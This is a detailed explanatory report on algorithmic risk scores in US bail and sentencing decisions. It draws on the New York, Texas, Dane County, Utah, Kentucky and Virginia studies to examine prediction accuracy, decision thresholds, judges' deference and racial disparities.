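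Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, of whom 40 per cent miss court, and jails another, of whom at most 25 per cent would have missed it. Suppose also that the groups are alike in every respect that might affect her priorities. However she weighs a missed court date against a needless detention, she should have jailed the first group before the second, so she must have misjudged the risks. The 25 per cent ceiling can be estimated because cases are assigned to judges by chance, and more lenient judges released some defendants like those she jailed.

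Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes. This is a minimum because a judge counts as mistaken only if no set of priorities could explain their decisions. ScienceBlog reports that the median judge makes such mistakes on about 24 per cent of defendants when the analysis includes race and whether the charge is a felony.

The case for replacing judges was weaker than in 2018. A program that took over only the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes improved on the judges alone, but one that took over every decision might do better or worse, depending on how the policymaker weighs missed court dates against detention. ScienceBlog puts the possible improvement at up to 20 per cent, but Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes Rambachan as saying that full replacement has "ambiguous effects". A judge who is right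 about most defendants may have information about them that the program lacks.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used chance assignment to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions and the rest to differences in risk. In other estimates from the same city, a sophisticated algorithm also discriminated against Black defendants, even though its training data left out race. The fairness gains in the 2018 simulation may therefore not carry over to another program.

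### The few judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether a judge who has a program's advice can still know better in a particular case. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges receive a recommendation to release or detain, and often override it.

A judge may override the program because they know more about the defendant, or only because they are stricter or more lenient. To separate the two, the economists compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, they compared that judge with a rule that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge whose overrides reflect only leniency will have the same rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) as the rule. A lower rate means the judge predicts better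 than the program.

Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70 per cent chose whom to override no better than at random. The results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates or only new violent crime, which makes it less likely that they had measured the wrong aim.

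The other 10 per cent beat the program. The sample had 62 judges, so this group is about six people, and conclusions about them are tentative. Their politics and years of experience were similar to their colleagues', but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the program about as often as the others, for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They stood out for their use of information that the program did not have.

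The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk, and too little on aggravating circumstances, which are a better one. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling and less likely to require money bail.

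Angelova and colleagues also repeated the imitation test. The weaker judges did worse than programs that copied their habits, as in New York. The few better judges did better than the programs that copied them, which an average over all judges does not show.

A court could in principle give full discretion to the judges who forecast best and restrict the others. But a judge's skill shows only after many cases, defendants cannot choose their judge, and ranking judges by their forecasts would be hard to reconcile with judicial independence. Researchers have used randomised trials to study a separate question, whether judges as a group decide better when they receive a risk score.

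### Twenty-one judges, twenty-one rules

Defenders of human judges often say that every case is different and that no formula can capture how a judge weighs it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Most of the cases involved the more serious misdemeanours. After hearing the prosecution and the defence, a magistrate could grant a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, or require cash bail. The magistrates did not grant a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of the cases.

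For each magistrate, the team generated a large set of simple decision trees that fitted the magistrate's decisions about equally well. In about 18 per cent of cases, every tree in the set predicted the wrong decision. The team read the records of 100 of these cases and found an ordinary explanation each time: an error on a form, charges in another county, or a detail from the hearing that the database lacked. One man said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond. Martin's hospital letter, in the invented burglary case, was a similar kind of fact.

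After the team removed these cases, a tree no more than five questions deep could reproduce at least 85 per cent of the decisions of 17 magistrates. Removing them makes the trees look more accurate, since it discards the cases they got wrong. With all cases included, the best tree matched between about 60 and 99 per cent of decisions, depending on the magistrate. Still, the finding fits older British research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, in which a two-factor rule best accounted for the bail decisions of three-quarters of the participants.

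The magistrates followed different rules. Age was important for all 21 and the number of past warrants for 19, while whether the defendant was African American was among the leading factors for 12. When the team matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. For defendants aged 24 or under, the models of two magistrates predicted opposite decisions in 94 per cent of cases.

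The matching relied on recorded facts, so there may have been good reasons for some of these disagreements that the data do not show. But such reasons could affect both percentages, and they less easily explain the gap between them. Mullainathan, a co-author of the New York study, writes in a later working paper that different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and that the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. He also acknowledges that algorithms in practice have often helped less than researchers hoped.

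The Texas data contained no outcomes after release, so Manchanda and colleagues could not determine which magistrate was right about young defendants. They do not propose replacing any of the magistrates, and they want people to remain in charge because formulas are sometimes wrong, circumstances are sometimes unusual, and errors in criminal records are common.

### Which mistake is worse, and who answers for it

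The 24.7 per cent figure for New York was calculated with the judges' jailing rate held fixed, and Angelova and colleagues used each judge's own release rate in the mid-Atlantic city. A program that replaced the judges would need its own risk threshold for detaining someone, and no amount of data can determine what that threshold should be.

A simple formula makes the choice visible. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will miss court, *M* the harm done by a missed date, and *J* the harm done by jailing someone who would have come back. If we ignore the cost of jailing people who would indeed have missed court, detention does less expected harm than release when:

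*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *J*, or equivalently *p* > *J* / (*J* + *M*)

Someone who thinks a needless detention is four times as bad as a missed court date should detain a defendant only when the predicted chance of a missed date is above 80 per cent. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad should detain above 50 per cent, and someone who thinks a missed date is four times as bad should detain above 20 per cent. All three could accept all of the same program's predictions and still disagree about whether to detain any defendant between 20 and 80 per cent. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, interviewed by Courthouse News, calls whom to jail a philosophical and political question.

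At present each judge sets a threshold privately and may not apply it consistently. One real advantage of automation is that a legislature adopting a program would have to write the threshold down, and voters and courts could then challenge it. Manchanda and colleagues argue that a published formula is more accountable than a judge, because anyone can test it on thousands of cases, while appeal courts tend to defer to the lower-court judge. In Bovens's sense, though, a formula is more accountable only if someone has to defend the threshold and can change it.

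A public threshold would still not settle whether a particular defendant would come back to court. If the limit is 50 per cent and his predicted risk of not returning is 55 per cent, then by the program's own estimate he has a 45 per cent chance of returning if released. Like Martin, he would need a hearing to show that he would return.

A mistaken release is also easier to discover than a mistaken detention. When a released defendant disappears, the court knows who he is and which judge released him. But nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back, which is why the researchers had to work around missing outcomes, and he cannot prove it on appeal. An official who fears criticism, whether a judge deciding one case or a legislator setting a threshold for all of them, therefore has a reason to detain more people than their own view of the two harms would justify, even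 with a more accurate program.

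## Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah: what judges do with a score

The New York simulation compared judges with a program that would replace them. American courts that use risk scores usually give the score to a judge instead, who can ignore it. Even an accurate score does not improve a judge's decisions if the judge disregards it or already knows what it shows.

A randomised trial can directly measure how a score affects judges' decisions. Court staff give judges the score in some cases, picked by chance, and withhold it in the others. Chance makes the two groups of defendants alike, so any difference in how judges treat them that is too large to be luck must come from the score. Researchers at Harvard and other universities have run such trials in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties. Judges in both places moved modestly towards the scoring tool's recommendations. In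 Dane County, where the final results are in, giving judges the score made no detectable difference to new arrests, missed court dates or time in jail.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

Both trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, a points sheet that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges soon after an arrest. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, paid for its development. The designers wanted a tool that would be informative anywhere in the United States and would not require interviewing the defendant, according to the first report on the Dane County trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020).

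Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which publishes the tool's rules, lists the sheet's nine inputs and their points in its guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The inputs are age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest, past misdemeanour convictions, past felony convictions, past convictions for violence, court dates missed in the last two years, court dates missed before that, and any past sentence to jail or prison. Race and sex are not inputs. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag that warns of a new arrest for violence.

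Kyle, an invented defendant, is 24. The police arrest him for stealing a bicycle while he has a drug possession charge pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, for shoplifting, for which he was fined, and he missed one court date last year. Nothing in his record involves violence.

| Fact about Kyle | Points: missing court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 24 | not used | 0 | 0 |
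| Current charge is not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One court date missed in the last two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Result | score of 4 | score of 4 | no flag |

The pending drug charge accounts for three of the five points that count towards Kyle's new-arrest score, although no court has convicted him of it. If he were 22, his age would add two points and raise the score to 5.

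Each jurisdiction draws up a table, called a decision-making framework, that turns the two scores into a recommendation for the judge. Under Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework Standard* (2018), Kyle's 4 on both scales leads to release at the second of five levels of supervision, with two phone contacts a month where the county offers them. If he were 22, he would be on the third level. If the prosecutor had dropped the drug charge before the new arrest, he would be on the first, with one phone contact a month and reminders of his court dates.

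Each Utah county may modify the table, according to a guide from Utah Courts. Dane County, Wisconsin, used one that recommended either release without payment or one of several levels of cash bail. Kyle's scores would be the same in both places, but the recommendation would depend on local policy. The judge is free to depart from that recommendation. Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* calls the PSA "simply one source of information for judges to consider".

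Kyle could learn far more about his result than Eric Loomis could about his COMPAS score. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show the defendant's result on all nine factors, along with the three scores, in every report. It also prohibits staff from adding up the points by hand, to avoid mistakes. Because the points are published, Kyle's lawyer can show exactly how much a wrongly recorded missed court date would change his score. But a score of 4 is not a probability, so neither the lawyer nor the judge can tell from it how likely Kyle is to return to court.

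### Dane County: more agreement, no fewer errors

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners hold the first hearing after an arrest. A commissioner can accept a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, or demand cash bail. Some defendants avoid jail by paying the bail. A defendant with a signature bond may still be held for another reason, such as a request from immigration authorities.

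The trial randomised by case number. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the commissioner a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only if the last digit was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, point out that prosecutors could not manipulate the assignment because only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up. In every case the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

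Cases entered the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The most widely cited results cover 1,891 people from the first twelve months, each followed for a year. Commissioners granted signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and 705 of the 948 with it, so the score made them neither harsher nor more lenient overall. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions in both groups with the tool's recommendations and found that the score brought commissioners' decisions closer to those recommendations.

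| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Tool: cash bail. Commissioner: signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool: signature bond. Commissioner: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Commissioners who never saw the recommendation made decisions that matched it in 69.9 per cent of cases, presumably because they had much of the same information. Providing the printout raised that rate by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18.

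The selective-labels problem described in connection with New York makes it hard to tell whether the changed decisions were better, since nobody knows how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in errors without knowing the total. The share of defendants who got a signature bond and were then arrested again was 22.4 per cent without the printout and 21.3 per cent with it, so wrong releases fell by about one point. The share who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent. Both groups should contain the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, so if 0.7 points more of them got one, needless cash bail must have fallen by 0.7 points.

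Together these changes amount to less than two percentage points, well within the range of chance. The same calculation for missed court dates gives a small change in the wrong direction. With slightly updated data and a more careful statistical method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error for any of the three outcomes the PSA predicts. But an improvement of a few points could go undetected in a sample this size.

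The researchers also estimated how the tool would have done alone. No group in the trial left the decision to the tool, but the cases where commissioners disagreed with it supply most of the missing information. Without the printout, commissioners gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and court records show how those people behaved. For another 89 people, the tool recommended a signature bond but the commissioner demanded cash. How they would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown, so the researchers calculated the best and worst cases. Even allowing for that uncertainty, the tool would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the commissioners did, especially on non-white defendants, with no significant difference in wrong releases. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same inputs, was also needlessly harsher.

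This result can be reconciled with the mid-Atlantic study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges did worse than the program, because that study held each judge's release rate fixed. The Dane County comparison used the county's own table, and following the tool would have meant cash bail for about 36 per cent of defendants, while the commissioners required it from about 25 per cent. A more lenient table would have produced fewer needless bail orders from the same scores, so the result is evidence against the combination of scores and table more than against the scores.

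The final results, from all 30 months of cases, were no more encouraging. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports larger changes in decisions for some defendants than the early averages suggest. Among people who scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58 per cent without it. More frequent bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. Yet 28 per cent of all defendants in the printout group had a new arrest, against 27 per cent in the other group, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either.

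Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The PSA may have sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect. By their estimate, only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and the rest would behave the same on either. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could have improved outcomes very little.

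In the early data, Greiner and colleagues found that types and amounts of bail varied less among cases with the printout, which is one sign of a benefit that error rates don't measure. Given how much the Texas magistrates differed over similar defendants, more consistent treatment may be worth having even if it prevents no crime.

### Utah: decisions on paper

The Utah trial took place in four Utah counties (Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber), where judges made the first bail decision from a file on a computer screen, without a hearing or argument from lawyers. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two of sworn explanation from the arresting officer, any criminal records the judge chose to look up and, for a randomly chosen group of defendants, the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study.

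Here the judges were harsher than the tool. When judges had no score, they imposed cash bail despite the tool favouring release in 52.7 per cent of all cases, or about 80 per cent of the cases in which it recommended release. When they had the score, those shares were 46.1 per cent and about 72 per cent. Judges released 18.3 per cent of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6 per cent when they had one. With nearly 5,000 cases in each group, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

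The reversal has more to do with the judges than with the tool. In both states the tool recommended something stricter than simple release for roughly a third of defendants, though in Utah that could mean supervision instead of cash. Dane County's commissioners demanded cash from a quarter of defendants, while Utah's judges demanded it from about four-fifths. One possible reason is that Utah's judges decided without a hearing, so nobody could tell them about a defendant's job or sick child. But the two states also differ in their laws, customs and defendants, and Utah's software could not score people with certain out-of-state records. We therefore cannot conclude from the trials that a hearing would have made the judges more lenient.

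Agreement with the tool rose by a similar amount in both places. In Utah it rose from about 42 to 48 per cent, so the score changed roughly one decision in 17, even though a judge with little information in the file might seem to need it more.

The Utah figures also include new arrests over the following two years. Among defendants whose files contained no score but whom the tool would have recommended for release, 9.8 per cent of those the judge released were arrested again, compared with 14.0 per cent of those given cash bail. The judges may have recognised the riskier people from the officer's statement, or cash bail may have made new arrests more likely, for instance because someone who had to find the money fell behind on rent and began to steal. The raw figures fit both explanations, and an ordinary risk score would not distinguish between them.

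### Four kinds of defendant

A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but not what will happen if the judge requires cash bail. A judge who reads a high score as a reason for bail is therefore assuming that bail would help. Imai and colleagues avoid this assumption by sorting defendants according to what each defendant would do under each decision.

| Kind of defendant | If released without bail | If given cash bail |
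|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

"Hopeless" is an unkind label for people whom this particular decision would not affect. Some of them might respond well to drug treatment or a place to live.

Suppose a court deals with two groups of 100 defendants, and in each group 40 would be arrested again if released without bail. The first group consists of 55 safe, 30 preventable, 5 backlash and 10 hopeless defendants. Cash bail for everyone in this group would cut the number arrested again from 40 to 15. The second group consists of 50 safe, 5 preventable, 10 backlash and 35 hopeless defendants, and cash bail for everyone would raise the number from 40 to 45. Every defendant in both groups could have the same risk score of 40 per cent, even though cash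 bail would make the public safer only in the first group.

A triage score would estimate the probability that a defendant belongs to each of the four kinds. Whoever runs the system would then assign a loss to each decision for each kind of defendant. That loss can include regret, an extra penalty for an unnecessary decision, such as cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. In these terms, the Dane County estimate implies that only about one defendant in 20 was of the preventable kind.

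Nobody can observe both columns of the table for the same person. A defendant who gets cash bail and stays out of trouble may be safe or preventable, and no later event will reveal which. The Utah researchers therefore assume that the losses attached to each outcome add up, and that no hidden fact influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. The second assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because the judges decided from files that the researchers also obtained. The researchers have built a method for evaluating decisions, but no court yet has a triage score to use.

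### The price of a needless bail order

Whether the Utah judges did better with the PSA depends on how bad one thinks cash bail is compared with a new arrest. Judges with the score issued about 53 fewer cash bail orders per 1,000 defendants. Combining the arrest rates in Imai and colleagues gives about 171 people per 1,000 with a new arrest when the judge had the score, and about 163 when the judge did not. The difference of eight could easily be chance. If it were real, someone who thinks a new arrest is five times as bad as a cash bail order should want judges to have the score, and someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should not.

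The researchers' fuller analysis points the same way. The more weight they give to the harm of cash bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which decisions made with the PSA come out better. They tell decision-makers to set these weights according to their own values.

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared commissioners who decided without the printout to the tool alone, varying how bad a needless bail order was relative to a wrong release from 0.01 to 100 times. When the outcome was a missed court date, the commissioners did better at ratios of 1.63 and above. By the formula for bail thresholds used earlier for New York, a ratio of 1.63 means demanding cash only above a 62 per cent risk. When the outcome was a violent arrest, the commissioners did better from a ratio of 0.35 upwards. Below these ratios the data could not show which did better, and the tool did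 not do better at any ratio. Someone who strongly dislikes needless bail therefore has reason to oppose letting the tool decide in Dane County, but to support showing it to judges in Utah.

Officials make this choice when they set the local table. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success* advises that a group of policymakers and community members help draw it up. Wide consultation is sensible, but a working group that has disbanded cannot answer for the table two years later. A permanent body should be responsible for it, and should have to state how many needless bail orders it would accept to prevent one new arrest. The printout in both trials showed the judge the defendant's record, scores and recommendation, but no such figure. A judge who follows the recommendation is adopting somebody's trade-off between bail orders and arrests, possibly without knowing what it is.

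### How much do judges defer?

Both trials show that a score influences judges, but they do not establish the automation bias that Danielle Citron warned about after the Loomis case. A judge who changes a decision after learning of three missed court dates may be using the printout as intended. A clean test for automation bias would involve putting wrong scores in some files and checking whether judges noticed, which no court could ethically do to real defendants.

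The best evidence for automation bias in the trials comes from Dane County's high scorers. Commissioners demanded cash bail from more of them when given a printout with a high-risk score, although the scores there poorly predicted who would come back to court. The commissioners seem to have given the scores too much weight, though they could hardly have known this at the time. The extra bail orders caused no measurable increase in days in jail.

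Other figures suggest that judges still used their own judgement. Dane County's commissioners departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases and Utah's judges in about half. The score also sometimes made judges more lenient, though one might expect officials who fear blame for a bad release to become only more cautious. In Utah, when the tool recommended release, the share of defendants released without bail rose from about 20 to 28 per cent. When it recommended something stricter, the share hardly changed. In Dane County, the printout made some decisions stricter and others more lenient.

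Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 review, which separates three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide differently when they have it. On the third, they find that judges often override the tool, and they find no sign that judges substitute scores for thinking. They say that judges with the PSA in Dane County followed it 70 per cent of the time. In the trial's own table, the figure is 75.5 per cent for that group and 69.9 per cent for commissioners who had no printout. The error does not affect their argument. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the tool, so a rate of agreement is weak evidence of deference.

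Laboratory studies in the review also found modest effects. In one, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, participants became more accurate with advice but remained less accurate than the algorithm, so they may have relied on its advice too little. The effect of the advice on predictions about high-risk defendants also differed by race. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending after real courts and agencies introduced risk tools, but more than half of those studies had serious weaknesses.

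The review is a selective synthesis, and nearly all its evidence comes from the United States. It treats Dane County as the only randomised field trial, so its conclusions do not reflect the Utah trial. The effect in Utah was also modest, although a fall of 53 cash bail orders per 1,000 defendants would matter a good deal to the people affected.

Neither trial can rule out that judges will rely more heavily on scores over time. Dane County's commissioners decided half their cases without the printout throughout the trial, which kept them in practice. A court that adopts the tool for every case will eventually have judges who have never set bail without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from other fields showing that automation bias varies with workload, so the same judges might defer more if their caseload doubled. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for studies that follow judges over longer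 periods, and note that in Virginia's records the influence of a risk tool faded over time.

A trial that compares judges with and without a score also does not measure what happens to a judge who overrides it. Commissioners received a recommendation only in even-numbered cases. If one of them released a defendant against that recommendation and the defendant then hurt someone, a printout in the file would show that the commissioner had overridden the county's own tool.

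## Kentucky and Virginia: who takes the blame for departing from a recommendation

Judges who release a defendant on a tool's advice can point to that advice if the release goes wrong, a protection they lose if they override the tool. The most useful evidence on how much this matters comes from Kentucky and Virginia. Most Kentucky judges already heard defendants' risk levels before 2011, when the legislature told them how to act on those levels, and they began releasing many more people without money bail. Virginia advised its judges to keep low-risk offenders out of jail or prison, and they declined more than half the time.

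### The Kentucky rule

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 first bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer phoned the judge within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

The officer could also mention a risk level, which came from a sheet of yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a past felony conviction added one. Judges didn't hear the points, only whether the total counted as low risk (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

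A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, and the points sheet stayed the same. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The legislature wanted to reduce the jail population, so it set a cut-off that recommended release without money bail for far more defendants than judges had been releasing that way. About 90 per cent of defendants scored low or moderate, yet judges had been releasing only 32 per cent without money bail. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only people with fewer than 4 points, but the legislature extended it to people with fewer than 14.

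### Either side of 14 points

After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. There was no such rise among high-risk defendants. But the law also required discussion of the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have changed their decisions because they were hearing the risk level for the first time.

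Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared defendants just below a cut-off with those just above it to isolate the recommendation's effect. Defendants with 13 and 14 points have nearly the same predicted risk, but after June 2011 only those with 13 had a recommendation in their favour. The table shows how much more often judges released the lower-scoring group without money bail.

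| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | What the law changed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | Only the lower group gained a recommendation |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | Both groups gained the same recommendation |

The gap at 14 points existed before the law because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and defendants just above the line more often had a felony conviction. Neither difference changed in June 2011, so Albright attributed the additional 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation. Among defendants with 14 points, judges released only 16 per cent without money bail, so the effect is an increase of about 40 per cent.

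The lower cut-off provides a check because nobody there gained an advantage in recommendations, so the gap should have grown only if some judges had not heard the labels before the law. It grew from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which implies that judges were already using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone added 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the line. The correction is approximate because fewer than three months of data came from before the law.

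### An error that costs the judge less

Albright explains why a recommendation would change the decision of a judge who already knew the risk level. The explanation starts from the imbalance described for New York: a mistaken release is easier to see than a mistaken detention. A judge who cares about their reputation therefore has a reason to require money bail even from fairly safe people.

In Albright's model, the judge compares two costs to their own standing. Let *p* be the chance that a released defendant misses court or is arrested again, and *B* the blame the judge would get for it. Let *q* be the chance that a defendant who is given money bail stays in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of having detained him. The judge demands money when:

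*p* × *B* > *q* × *D*, or equivalently *p* > *q* × *D* / *B*

Suppose half of defendants cannot pay bail, and a release that goes wrong is five times as bad for the judge as a detention. The judge will then require money bail from anyone whose risk is above 10 per cent. If the legislature recommends release, and the judge expects only half the blame when a recommended release goes wrong, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent risk would have needed bail money before the law but is now released without it, although nobody has learned anything new about him.

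If recommendations worked only by informing judges, this law should have changed little, because most judges already had the information. Albright also looked at people accused of a misdemeanour who had no risk points. Their low risk was obvious, so the label "low risk" could have given judges little new information. Releases without money bail still rose in this group by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. Albright explains in McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

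These results show fairly well that the recommendation had an effect of its own, but not that blame was the reason. Judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Some may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The label "moderate" is also vague, and the recommendation showed judges that lawmakers considered such a risk acceptable. All these explanations predict more releases below 14 points and no change above, and Albright claims only that the findings are consistent with a change in the consequences judges face for errors.

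The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to, though a law that compels release protects judges from blame more than a recommendation does. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics complained that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. That case supports the idea that departing from a tool's recommendation is risky for an official. It also conflicts with the model's simplifying assumption that nobody blames a judge for a crime committed by someone who had to pay for release.

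### Kentucky's judges drift back

Albright's data end in mid-2013, but Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law followed its effects for longer. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of that increase had disappeared by 2016. Judges had gradually returned towards their old habits, and the response also differed between counties.

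The law had even less effect on the number of people in jail. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, an economist, concluded that the Kentucky and Virginia reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. The use of money bail can fall without a similar fall in detention, because some people who no longer have to pay would have paid and gone home anyway.

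A theory based on blame doesn't easily explain the drift, because if the legislature's recommendation protected judges from blame in 2011, it should still have protected them in 2016. Perhaps judges found the protection weaker than they had hoped after some of the people they released committed crimes. Or perhaps they complied with the new law only while it was getting attention. Kentucky also used a different scoring method after June 2013, which makes the later years harder to compare.

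### Virginia: advice that judges often declined

Virginia adopted its tool for budgetary reasons. The state abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime, so it needed to free prison beds. The legislature set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a points sheet to identify those least likely to be convicted of a new felony within three years. The sheet went into use statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise have faced jail or prison. It scored them on age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record.

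If the offender scored below the cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative could be probation or, for somebody facing prison, a short jail sentence. Virginia's general sentencing guidelines require a written explanation for any sentence outside the recommended range. But the state added diversion as another acceptable outcome and kept the ordinary range, so a judge could ignore the tick and send the person to jail without explaining why.

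Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the tool changed sentencing but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. A 2019 draft of the article reports that offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Yet fewer than half of those recommended for diversion got it. Virginia's judges do not dislike guidance in general. They have agreed with the sentencing guidelines in more than 75 per cent of over half a million felony cases, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2024 Annual Report* (2024).

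Shorter sentences for some eligible offenders were balanced by longer ones for others. Before the tool was introduced, about 79 per cent of eligible offenders went to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that this share changed by an estimated one percentage point or less, and the rate of new felony convictions by less than one point. Neither change was statistically significant. As in Kentucky, the tool's influence declined over time.

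Judges' departures from the scores varied with the offender's age, sex and race. The appendix compares offenders who had the same judge, the same risk score and the same sentence under the guidelines. Those under 23 got sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older offenders, and women got sentences about 12 per cent shorter than men. Black offenders got sentences about 12 per cent longer than others.

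Leniency towards the young was probably deliberate. Courts have long treated youth as a reason to punish less, but young people scored as higher risk on the points sheet. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may fully understand the risk. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that some of the judges' apparent prediction errors in research such as the New York bail study may have been leniency of this kind.

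The longer sentences for Black offenders are harder to defend. The 2019 draft reports no detectable change in the statewide racial gap after the tool was introduced, but the gap widened in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient despite a high score when the defendant was white. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. That study also found that low-risk offenders received less jail time and that judges appeared to discriminate against Black offenders in how they used the advice.

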